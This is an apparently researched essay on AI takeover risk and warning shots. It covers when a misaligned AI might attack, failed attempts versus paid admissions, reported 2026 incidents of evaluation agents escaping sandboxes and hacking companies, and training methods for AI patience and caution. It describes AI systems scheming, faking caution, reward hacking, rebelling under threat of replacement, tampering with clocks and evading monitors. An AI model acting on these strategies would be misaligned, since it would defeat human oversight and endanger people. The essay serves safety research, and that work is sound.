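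One attack might set off others. AIs that had planned to wait would expect humans to start searching for them, so their loss hazard h would rise and they might strike before they were ready. That could expose many misaligned AIs within days, but humans would have to deal with all of them at once.

### The mutiny analogy

AI safety researchers had earlier disagreed about whether a competent AI would ever give this kind of warning. One of them compared the situation to a mutiny on a ship. Sailors who want to mutiny keep quiet until enough of the crew has lost patience with the captain and each sailor knows the others are ready. Discontent may grow gradually for months without the captain ever seeing a small, failed mutiny.

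The argument behind the analogy involves three separate abilities: taking over, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would work yet. All three could improve smoothly. But if AIs learn to deceive people and judge their odds long before they can take over, they will not try until they are likely to succeed, so the first attempt that humans see would probably work.

A critic replied that people deceive each other constantly and often get caught, so AIs will too. The critic accepted that the world might never see a failed takeover attempt but thought this mattered little, because lesser failures would come first. The critic gave a 95% chance of AI deception that causes minor damage, 90% of something comparable to a crime such as embezzlement, 60% of a major attack such as an AI secretly blowing up a building, and 20% of a failed attempt to take over the world. These estimates assume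 that progress is gradual and that developers have not solved the problem by the time AIs can do each kind of harm.

The two sides therefore disagreed more about how people would respond than about what would happen. The researcher who proposed the analogy expected minor incidents to make companies and governments only moderately more careful. In a related debate, one definition counted an event as a warning shot only if it would change the minds of half of current sceptics. Others objected that by this standard even COVID-19 might not count as a warning about worse pandemics. Several smaller incidents might together persuade people even if no single one would.

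The analogy works best for sailors who can wait. A sailor whom the captain will put ashore at the next port has to act before then or give up, however good the sailor's judgement. Similarly, an AI facing replacement could attack even when it knows it is very unlikely to succeed. One researcher estimated about a 5% chance that an AI with little to gain from waiting would make an attempt with about a 1% chance of success, get part of the way and fail. A warning could therefore come from an AI that judges its odds well but is short of time, as well as from the bad forecasters titotal describes.

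### Failed attempts or paid admissions

In the forum discussion of Forethought's proposal to pay risk-averse AIs to cooperate, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggested that humans might prefer risk-seeking AIs. A takeover attempt with very little chance of success could benefit both sides, because the AI would get a chance at an enormous prize and humans would get clear evidence that helped them avoid a later takeover. A cautious AI might instead do nothing, or accept payments until a later AI took over.

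Elliott Thornley replied that a risk-neutral AI will attempt a takeover only if it has some real chance of success. Using illustrative numbers from a post by Fabien Roger, Thornley put that chance at more than 1%, a fairly large risk to run in the near term. Thornley also expected that a takeover attempt would convince people only if it got quite far, which would make it more likely to succeed.

People might still explain away a failed takeover attempt. The AI could claim to have been acting in humanity's interests, and its developer might keep the news quiet. The public might blame one company's blunder, or say that AIs just do strange things sometimes. Thornley added that if near-term takeover attempts were desirable, people working on AI safety should be doing radically different things.

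Thornley would prefer to get evidence of misalignment by paying AIs. A developer could give an AI some money, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, promise that nothing bad will happen to it if it disobeys, and explain that disobedience will count as proof of misalignment. A risk-averse AI that wanted paperclips would spend the money on paperclips instead. Anyone with access to the model could repeat the experiment. William MacAskill similarly argued, in reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, that evidence obtained by paying AIs would have much the same effect as a warning shot, without the damage.

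Greenblatt disagreed, arguing that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a complicated result from a laboratory that had made a deal with its own AI. Greenblatt also expected developers to be reluctant to deploy a model that had just admitted to being misaligned. They might keep retraining until their models stopped accepting deals, which could favour models with worse motives. Training for caution might also produce misaligned AIs too wary to accept a deal.

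Greenblatt seems right that an AI spending $100 on paperclips would look more silly than dangerous. The promise of no consequences is also hard to keep, since a developer who finds that a model is misaligned has a strong reason to change it. But Greenblatt's overall conclusion was close to Thornley's: he would probably prefer risk-averse AIs, perhaps alongside some risk-neutral ones for experiments. One reason is that the value of extra evidence falls faster than the value of extra work. After a few clear cases of misalignment, another adds little, but developers could still use more safety research from AIs they had paid.

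### When a warning is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let p be the chance that an early attempt succeeds, and q the chance that people recognise a failed one as a warning. Suppose the risk of a later takeover is 20%, and that a recognised warning halves it. With an early attempt, the total risk is

p + (1 − p) × (0.2 − 0.1q)

Without one, it is 0.2. The attempt therefore lowers the total risk if

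q > 8p/(1 − p)

An attempt with a 2% chance of success makes humans safer overall if they would recognise the warning more than about 16% of the time. At a 10% chance of success, they would have to recognise it about 89% of the time. If the chance of success is above one in nine, the attempt increases total risk even if they always heed the warning.

The next table varies the other assumptions. The last three columns give the lowest q at which an early attempt reduces the total risk.

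| Later risk without a warning | Later risk after a recognised warning | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 2% | 4% | 22% |
| 20% | 10% | 8% | 16% | 89% |
| 20% | 18% | 40% | 82% | never |
| 5% | 2.5% | 38% | 78% | never |

Someone who puts the risk of a later takeover at 50% should welcome almost any feeble early attempt, while someone who puts it at 5% should usually hope there isn't one. How people respond to the attempt matters as much as whether they recognize it. As the third row shows, if they notice it but do little about it, even a 2% chance of disaster is hard to justify.

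Thornley's point about attempts that get far means that p and q probably rise together. Under the assumptions of the second row, an attempt with a 0.5% chance of success that would convince people 3% of the time slightly raises the total risk. An attempt with a 10% chance of success that would convince them 80% of the time also raises it. But an attempt with a 3% chance of success that would convince them 40% of the time lowers the risk from 20% to about 18.5%. Useful warnings may therefore come from a fairly narrow range of attempts, and humans cannot choose which kind they get.

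A failed attempt compares less favorably when the alternative is a paid admission. If an admission carried no risk of takeover and convinced people 30% of the time, an attempt with a 2% chance of success would have to convince them 47% of the time to be as good. So even if Greenblatt is right that failed attempts are much more persuasive, Thornley could still be right to prefer admissions if the difference is less than about 17 percentage points.

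The calculation also leaves out some harms. A failed attempt could kill people. The AI that forecasts worst may also be bad at fighting, and a feeble attack might persuade the public that AIs are harmless. Suppose an attempt has a 2% chance of success, and failing to recognise it would raise the later risk from 20% to 22%. People would then have to recognise such attempts 30% of the time, instead of 16%, to keep them from raising the overall risk. titotal thinks that a series of increasingly strong attacks would correct any false sense of security. But each attack is another chance for an AI to win. Ten independent attempts with a 2% chance each have an 18% chance of producing at least one success, almost as high as the 20% later risk they were supposed to reduce.

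### What is left after the gamblers are caught

Developers who find a reckless AI will retrain it or stop using it. Over time, this could leave them with misaligned AIs that are better at waiting.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 models: 60 are well-behaved, 20 are misaligned and reckless, and 20 are misaligned and patient. The developer tests them all by offering a poor opportunity to escape. Eighteen of the reckless models take it, and none of the patient ones do. Discarding those 18 reduces the misaligned share from 40% to 27%, but 20 of the 22 misaligned models that remain are patient. A second round of the same test would catch only about two of the 22. A developer who saw the number of failures fall from 18 to two might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

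Retraining the 18 models could be worse than discarding them. If half became well-behaved and the other half only learned to wait, the developer would have fewer misaligned models than at the start, but the number of patient ones would rise from 20 to 29.

Some researchers doubt that this would go unnoticed. They expect AIs' willingness to act secretly to change gradually from one generation to the next, in models that do many jobs. They think it would be odd for a model to care only about world conquest, identify with its successors, and wait several generations for one of them to act. A model with a wider mix of motives would lie or steal for smaller gains, and people would notice.

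The opposing worry is that AIs might learn to hide reliably long before they could take over, particularly if they were content for a later model to win. Researchers could then study only the AIs too weak to hide, and would have to hope that whatever worked on those also worked on much stronger ones. Fast progress would leave little time to find out. Armstrong's test is one way to investigate the gap between these two abilities, since it tries to make a patient AI behave like a reckless one while humans can still control it.

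### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were cheating on a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The hack lasted several days, and the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

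Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic later assessed four such incidents. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in any of the four. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error cannot explain it.

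The agents were trying to complete a test, not to take over the world. Their behaviour is also weak evidence about their discount rates. An agent that cares only about its current score would ignore the risk of getting caught next week, but so might a very patient agent that believed it was in a simulation and had nothing real to lose. The patient agent's act could look like a desperate gamble to outsiders even though the agent did not see it as one.

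The incidents fit the broader definition of a warning shot, because they did limited harm and many people took them as evidence of danger. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed its frontier development while it strengthened safeguards, and had helped organise an open letter from the industry. CyberScoop reported that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to demand more details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, someone who had followed the arguments for years describes being sceptical, deep down, until the agents' attack on Hugging Face.

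But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, according to an OpenAI presentation that Redwood Research cites. OpenAI conceded that some of the early signs could have led to an earlier response. So q was low for the first signs and much higher once another company had been hacked, roughly the pattern Thornley expects from takeover attempts.

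Some people also played down the incidents. An analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* joked that Anthropic was boasting about three break-ins. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected more carefully, agreeing that an AI with tools, persistence and one narrow objective can do severe harm without a secret long-term plan, but questioning whether this incident points to an eventual takeover.

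The agents were not trying to seize control, so the chance that they would do so was presumably tiny. By this calculation, even a low rate of recognition could make the incidents worthwhile as evidence, leaving aside the harm to the companies they hacked. It is less clear how much these warnings reduce the later risk. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, and that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Those are good reasons to expect fewer break-ins of this kind, but they do not show how a patient AI would behave if it knew about the review system.

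The agents also cheated on tasks unrelated to hacking. In Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities and motivations of AI agents, said this suggested a deeper problem. If Ladish is right, better containment would stop the break-ins but not remove their cause. Developers would have to change what their training rewards, then find out whether the agents had lost the tendency to cheat or now cheated only when they were less likely to be caught.

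## How training sets an AI's patience and caution

Developers could try to choose an AI's attitudes to time and risk during training, rather than wait to see whether it gambles. The discount factor γ, which many training algorithms already contain, is the obvious control for patience, but it governs how the algorithm learns from rewards, and the finished system may weigh the future quite differently.

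### What γ does during training

In reinforcement learning, the algorithm lets a model act, records the rewards and adjusts the model so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The discount factor, γ, determines how much credit an action gets for a reward that arrives later. If an action leads to a reward of 1 twenty steps later, it gets credit of 0.82 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.12 at γ = 0.9. At the lower setting, the model is slower to learn habits that are rewarded late, and may never learn them.

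The discount factor (γ) used in training affects which habits a model forms, but the goals behind those habits need not include a discount rate. A warehouse robot trained at γ = 0.9 might form the goal of having boxes on the right shelves, but γ would not determine whether that goal extends to next year's boxes. Carlsmith argues more generally that reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely but leaves open what goals, if any, form inside the model.

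Short-sighted training can also produce behaviour that makes sense only over many steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that language models write coherent paragraphs even though they learn by predicting one token at a time.

γ also applies per step, not per day. For a language model, a step is usually a token or a turn (one action and the response to it). An agent that starts a long simulation and checks the result a month later may use only two turns. So even a model that adopted γ as its own preference would prefer rewards that take fewer turns, but might not mind waiting a month.

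### How developers train language models now

Most language-model training doesn't discount later rewards. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set the discount factor γ to 1. This works because each training episode ends, which keeps the total reward finite. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which an agent receives a question, acts for several turns and gives a final answer, which earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. With no discount, a correct answer is worth as much after a hundred turns as after ten.

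Discounting later rewards can make agents worse at hard tasks. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to carry out requests across several apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm and turning off the others. With discounting, the agents made shorter attempts and failed more of the hard tasks. With the largest model, one existing method that used a discount factor (γ) of 0.95 completed 57% of the ordinary test tasks, while a standard method that gave the model less information about its progress completed 75%. Ma and colleagues attribute the poor result to the discount.

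Discounting may explain this. At γ = 0.95, a success 10 turns away counts for 60% of its full value, and one 40 turns away counts for 13%. A hasty approach that takes 10 turns and works a quarter of the time therefore earns more credit on average (0.15) than a thorough one that takes 40 turns and works 90% of the time (0.12).

On easy problems, the same pressure can be useful. *GEM* (2025) trained a small model to guess a number between 1 and 50, with a hint of "higher" or "lower" after each guess. Lower values of γ pushed the model towards the best strategy, halving the range each time. But GRPO, a popular training method, cannot use γ this way, so developers who rely on it limit the number of turns instead.

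Many developers also penalise length directly. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a simple version in which a correct answer loses a small amount of reward for each token. At 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens gets 0.8 and one of 5,000 gets 0.5, while a wrong answer gets nothing. Such penalties often make models less accurate. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that penalises length less on hard questions. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a coding agent, gives each successful attempt a token allowance and penalises only the tokens beyond it. An attempt that solves the task but hits a limit on length, turns or time gets half the reward.

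These penalties may teach a model to save effort without making it impatient. A developer could test this by offering an agent a better result if it leaves a program running overnight. Waiting would use almost no tokens, so an agent that only avoided long answers would accept, but an impatient one might not.

### Whether long tasks create long-term goals

If a model came to want exactly what undiscounted training rewards, it would care as much about the end of an episode as the beginning, and not at all about anything afterwards. It would have no reason to prepare a takeover that takes longer than an episode. Researchers disagree about whether training on longer and harder tasks would give models longer-term goals.

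In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on many kinds of task. Formally, Alex learns to maximise discounted reward up to the end of the current episode. But Magma wants a model that can do scientific research, so it chooses tasks that promote long-range planning. It then deploys a huge number of copies and gradually loses track of what they are doing. Cotra argues that Alex would eventually try to seize control, which would let it set its own rewards permanently if it wants reward, or stop obeying humans if it wants something else.

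Carlsmith thinks people sometimes assume too quickly that a model that seeks high reward on this episode will seek high reward forever, and finds Cotra's discussion unclear on this point. Suppose a model gives up 5% of its reward in one episode to gain something next week. Training makes that behaviour less likely, because it counts the lost reward but not the later gain. How reliably this removes long-term goals depends on what Carlsmith calls slack, the degree to which training allows less than the maximum reward. Training with little slack would eliminate the 5% sacrifice, but the behaviour might survive if there were more slack.

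Even a strict process exerts no such pressure if the long-term goal gives the model a reason to score well now, because the model then gives up nothing in training. A weak long-term interest could also survive because no training task offers a chance to act on it. Suppose a model values a perfect score at 1 and each of next century's paperclips at 0.001. If seizing control would produce 10,000 paperclips, control is worth 10 to the model. It would abandon the task for any chance of control above 10%, but would seem to care only about the task until it had such a chance.

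Correcting rewards late could also lengthen a model's horizon. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 by fooling a reviewer. A month later, an audit exposes the trick, so the developer changes the reward to −1 and retrains the model on the same action. If audits catch 60% of such tricks, a trick earns −0.2 on average, so training favours behaviour that will still look good in a month. This discourages petty cheating. But because a correction could come at any time, the training may also teach the model to accept low rewards now for the sake of its record much later, and a model that controlled the record could change it however it liked. One sceptic agreed that such training would lower a model's discount rate but did not accept that the result would be dangerous, since the model might come to want a long-term version of making people happy.

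Cotra expects punishment for failed attempts to have a similar effect. If Magma caught Alex trying to seize power and gave it a large negative reward, Alex would learn to avoid anything that humans could punish later, but it would still have reason to attempt a coup that would succeed before anyone could respond.

Some people make the stronger claim that long-term thinking is convergent, meaning that almost any method of building a very capable AI will produce it. They argue that the skills an AI needs to achieve goals within a week also work over a century, and that nobody knows how to build an AI that can think about the distant future without caring about it. Critics reply that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a brilliant AI could prefer one paperclip now to a hundred a minute later. Defenders of the claim agree that such an AI is possible but consider it unnatural and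 hard to produce on purpose.

Chess programs are a counterexample to the strictest form of the claim, because they plan many moves ahead but have no preferences about anything after the game. But their designers wrote down the goal, which the developer of a language model cannot do, so a language model that plans ahead may still have long-term goals.

Interest rates and the rate at which paperclips rust affect which plans yield the most paperclips at each date, but they do not determine a rational AI's discount rate, which reflects how much it cares about each date. For example, someone with a ρ of 20% who can borrow at 5% has a reason to borrow but not to become more patient.

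### Giving an AI a deadline

If long-term goals are the danger, a developer might give an AI a goal that expires. *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, an online post whose author claims no expertise, proposes this for an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. The oracle's utility would be zero after a set date. If that date were one year away, the oracle would gain nothing from a scheme to deceive its users that took two years to work. It might even tell people about the scheme if doing so increased its utility before the cut-off.

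The main practical difficulty is that nobody knows how to write a utility function into a language model. Even if somebody could, an AI with a fixed date would have almost nothing to lose as the date approached, so it might be more tempted by a theft that took an afternoon. After the date, it would have no reason to do anything, including answer honestly.

The AI would also need to know the time. The post suggests a clock based on radioactive decay, which would be hard to alter. The AI would have a reason to tamper with a less secure clock, because slowing it to half speed would double the time in which outcomes counted. Developers would have to shorten the deadline as AIs became faster, since a plan that takes two years today might take a more capable system a week.

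### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, makes the training short-sighted instead of the AI's goal. The algorithm credits each action only with the reward for that step, which amounts to setting γ to zero. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds a second reward for how much the action seems likely to help with the rest of the task:

reward for the step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

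The overseer must not base this approval on what actually happens next, so the agent can learn long plans only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this training gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control all of them.

Researchers tested whether a training method called MONA prevents multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high rewards through a series of actions its developers would not want. In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning more reward when the program passed more of the tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, often with the same answer to every test. With MONA, the model was still rewarded for writing correct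 tests but not for making them easy, because the reward for passing them came a step later. Its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then approved or rejected each loan from its summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It praised the finances of a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent, but when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that she had very little money to spare. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

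The third experiment used a simple game in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box in the hole. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, while MONA agents pushed in one box as intended. But when the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably.

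MONA fails if approval depends on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model read the summary and make a decision, then based approval on that decision. The model went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone.

MONA also limits performance, because an agent cannot learn a brilliant strategy that its overseers fail to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and turned out to be excellent. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because developers can still usually detect and correct reward hacking. MONA also does not protect against harm that takes a single step, so developers would have to keep each step too small to be dangerous.

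Developers could accept a little more risk for better performance by counting only the rewards from the next M steps. This cutoff is stricter than a low discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that is fifty steps away still counts for about 5. With M = 10, no reward that far away counts, however large it is.

Training with MONA does not make the finished AI impatient. The overseers reward foresight, so the AI may well learn to care about distant results, and it may also have picked up long-term goals earlier in training. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pursue reward hacks even though MONA gives it no incentive to learn them.

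### Changing time preference from the inside

Developers can also change a model's behavior after training by adding a signal to its internal activity, a method called steering. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used it on a version of Qwen3-4B to multiply the odds of the model choosing the long-term option by about 3.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 77%. Reversing the signal made the short-term option more likely and shifted the model's advice on open-ended questions from long-term strategy to dealing with whatever was most urgent.

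The useful range was narrow. The 3.4-fold increase came at a strength of 50, and by 60 the model's writing had become worse. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, and it comes from one small model.

A shift in odds of this size is also a weak safeguard. If a model would otherwise choose a harmful long-term plan half the time, an equally strong shift in the opposite direction would still leave it choosing that plan 23% of the time. And steering works only while somebody applies it, so an AI that copied its weights to another computer would run there without the added signal.

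### Training caution on small bets

Developers may find caution easier to train than impatience, because they can calculate the right answer to a bet. Forethought, whose proposal for cheap deals depends on risk-averse AIs, suggests offering models real lotteries during training. A model might choose between $4 for sure and a 50% chance of $10. The developer reinforces whichever choice has the higher expected utility under 1 − e^(−0.01w), runs the lottery if the model chose it, and lets the model spend its winnings, subject to safety checks. Here the right choice is the lottery, which is worth about $4.88 to an AI with that utility function. If both sums were ten times larger, the right choice would be the sure $40, because the lottery would be worth only about $38. The model therefore has to learn a specific degree of caution rather than always avoid risk.

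Forethought also suggests paying models during ordinary training. The developer would set the payment so that the behaviour with the highest average reward is also the behaviour that a suitably cautious AI would choose for the money. If rewards R run from 0 to 1, one rule that does this is

payment = −100 × ln(1 − 0.9R)

The utility of this payment is exactly 0.9R, so maximising the reward R also maximises utility. A reward of 0.5 pays about $60 and a reward of 1 pays about $230. However, a model indifferent to the money would earn the same rewards, so high rewards alone would not show that the model had become cautious.

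Developers can train an AI only on small bets, since they cannot give it real opportunities to take over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* uses a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD to test whether caution learned on small bets carries over to much larger ones. The training questions offer hypothetical prizes of up to $100, while the final test offers hypothetical prizes far larger than the world economy. In that test, the AI chooses between "Cooperate", which gives a better chance of a modest prize, and "Rebel", which gives a worse chance of an enormous one.

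| How the researchers trained Qwen3-8B | Share of safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training in caution | about 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | 70% |
| Imitating worked answers, with some questions that have tied best options | 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Steering its internal activity | 39% |

Other models gave similar results, and the training did little harm to general knowledge. But even the best-trained models chose to rebel about a third of the time. If a model had an independent 30% chance of rebelling at each of ten opportunities, it would have a 97% chance of rebelling at least once. The actual chance could be much lower if the model errs only on certain kinds of question, but a developer would then need to know which kinds.

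Small bets also don't determine how a model should treat large ones. The target AI values an even chance of $100 at $37.99. An AI whose utility is ln(1 + w/60) values it at $37.98, and their values for an even chance of $50 differ by less than a dollar. But the second AI's utility has no ceiling. If the choice were between a 50% chance of seizing a trillion dollars and a 51% chance of being paid by its developer for cooperating, the target AI would cooperate for $394, while the second would need about $630 billion. Forethought's plan to vary how much money the AI already has would help tell them apart. With $10,000 already, the second AI would value an even chance of $100 at almost $50, while the target AI's answer would stay the same.

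Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described a cautious character to a model instead of showing it examples of cautious choices. They wrote a list of first-person traits, including a preference for modest, reliable pay over risky attempts to gain much more. They gave the list to one copy of the model and trained a second copy, without the list, to respond as the first did. The training covered topics such as personal finance and charity but left out the benchmark's menus of bets with stated odds.

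Character training roughly matched the older methods on the benchmark's main questions. On two Qwen models, it did much better than those methods when the researchers changed the format, for example by replacing numerical odds with words or placing the decision inside a larger task. The best character-trained versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the benchmark's own kind of question. When the researchers asked models to divide a budget instead of choosing from a menu, the models trained the older way often put everything into the gamble, so they may have learned how to answer one type of question more than they learned caution.

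On two Gemma models, though, the older methods did as well or better, and the largest Gemma became so cautious that it turned down bets it should have taken. As a side effect, character training also made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards in a standard questionnaire. Leng and Nguyen found the same link between caution and impatience when they changed models' internal activity. A developer who trains an AI to be cautious may therefore have to reward it sooner.

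### The price of a short horizon

An AI that ignores everything beyond the current week would be of little use to a company that wants it to run a two-year drug trial. The company could divide the trial into weekly tasks and have people judge each one, much as MONA does, but those people would have to understand why every step mattered. A competitor that rewarded its AI for the final result might get better work, so commercial pressure favours training AIs on the long tasks that worry Cotra.

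Forethought argues that caution has a much smaller downside because it applies to the AI's own resources, not the user's. An AI could be careful with its wages and still recommend a risky investment to a client who wanted one. But RiskAverseOOD found that caution about the model's own money partly carried over to choices about saving lives and about a user's money. An AI that prefers saving 40 people for certain to a 50% chance of saving 100 may not be doing what its user wants.

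### Preferences that an AI would want to rewrite

Some discount curves would give an AI a reason to change itself. Suppose an AI discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.1 per day and can choose on day 30 between $100 immediately and $150 on day 40. Today it values the $100 at $25 and the $150 at $30, so it prefers to wait. On day 30, however, it will value the $150 at only $75 and take the $100. An AI that foresaw this would pay up to $5 today to stop its future self from switching.

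The most thorough solution would be for the AI to rewrite its preferences so that they no longer shift over time. It could permanently fix the weight of each calendar date at its present value. This would make the AI steadily more patient. On the first day, a one-day delay would reduce an outcome's value by 9%. Ten years later, a delay would have to last a whole year to reduce the value by 9%. A developer who had installed steep hyperbolic discounting as a safety measure could therefore end up with a patient AI.

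A moving cut-off has a similar weakness. An AI that always cares about only the next thirty days does not want its future self to save resources for day 31. It would rather fix the cut-off at thirty days from today, and by the evening of that last day it would have almost nothing to lose. Exponential discounting avoids both problems. Whether an AI could rewrite itself depends on its access to its own weights or training data.

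### Faking the trained preference

An AI that already wants vast resources and understands its situation would have a reason to pretend to be cautious. It could choose a sure $40 over a lottery worth $50 on average every time, and rebel once it had a good chance. Forethought accepts that training would probably fail against such an AI, and hopes to make the AI cautious before it can pretend.

Caution seems quick to teach, which is one reason for hope. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-4o 32 examples of cautious choices. The model then chose cautiously and described itself as cautious. Following instructions well takes much longer to learn, and may require the understanding and long-term goals that would allow an AI to pretend. Caution is also compatible with many goals. Training an AI to follow instructions means instilling one particular goal, but an AI that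 wants paperclips, staples or pens could be equally safe to pay if it were cautious enough about resources.

However, a preference that takes 32 examples to create may not take many more to remove. Months of later training on other tasks could unintentionally weaken it, so a test before that training would be weak evidence about the finished model. Forethought's idea of paying models throughout ordinary training might help, provided the models care about the payments.

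### More patience without more security

A developer might lower an AI's pure time preference ρ so that it works better on long projects or accepts deferred pay. If the developer kept replacing models at the same rate, the lower ρ could make the AI more dangerous. The table applies the earlier threshold, ρ/(ρ + h), to a risk-neutral AI that would gain only security from control.

| Pure time preference ρ | Loss hazard h | Lowest odds at which the AI gambles for security |
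|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year | 0.5 a year | 50% |
| 0.1 a year | 0.5 a year | 17% |
| 0.01 a year | 0.5 a year | 2% |
| 0.01 a year | 0.01 a year | 50% |

If the developer lowered ρ to 0.01, it would also have to lower h to 0.01 to bring the threshold back to 50%, which means keeping each model in service for a hundred years on average. No developer is likely to promise that, and few AIs would believe the promise. Storing old models and reviving them later might provide security for less money, at least for an AI that cares about its own weights.
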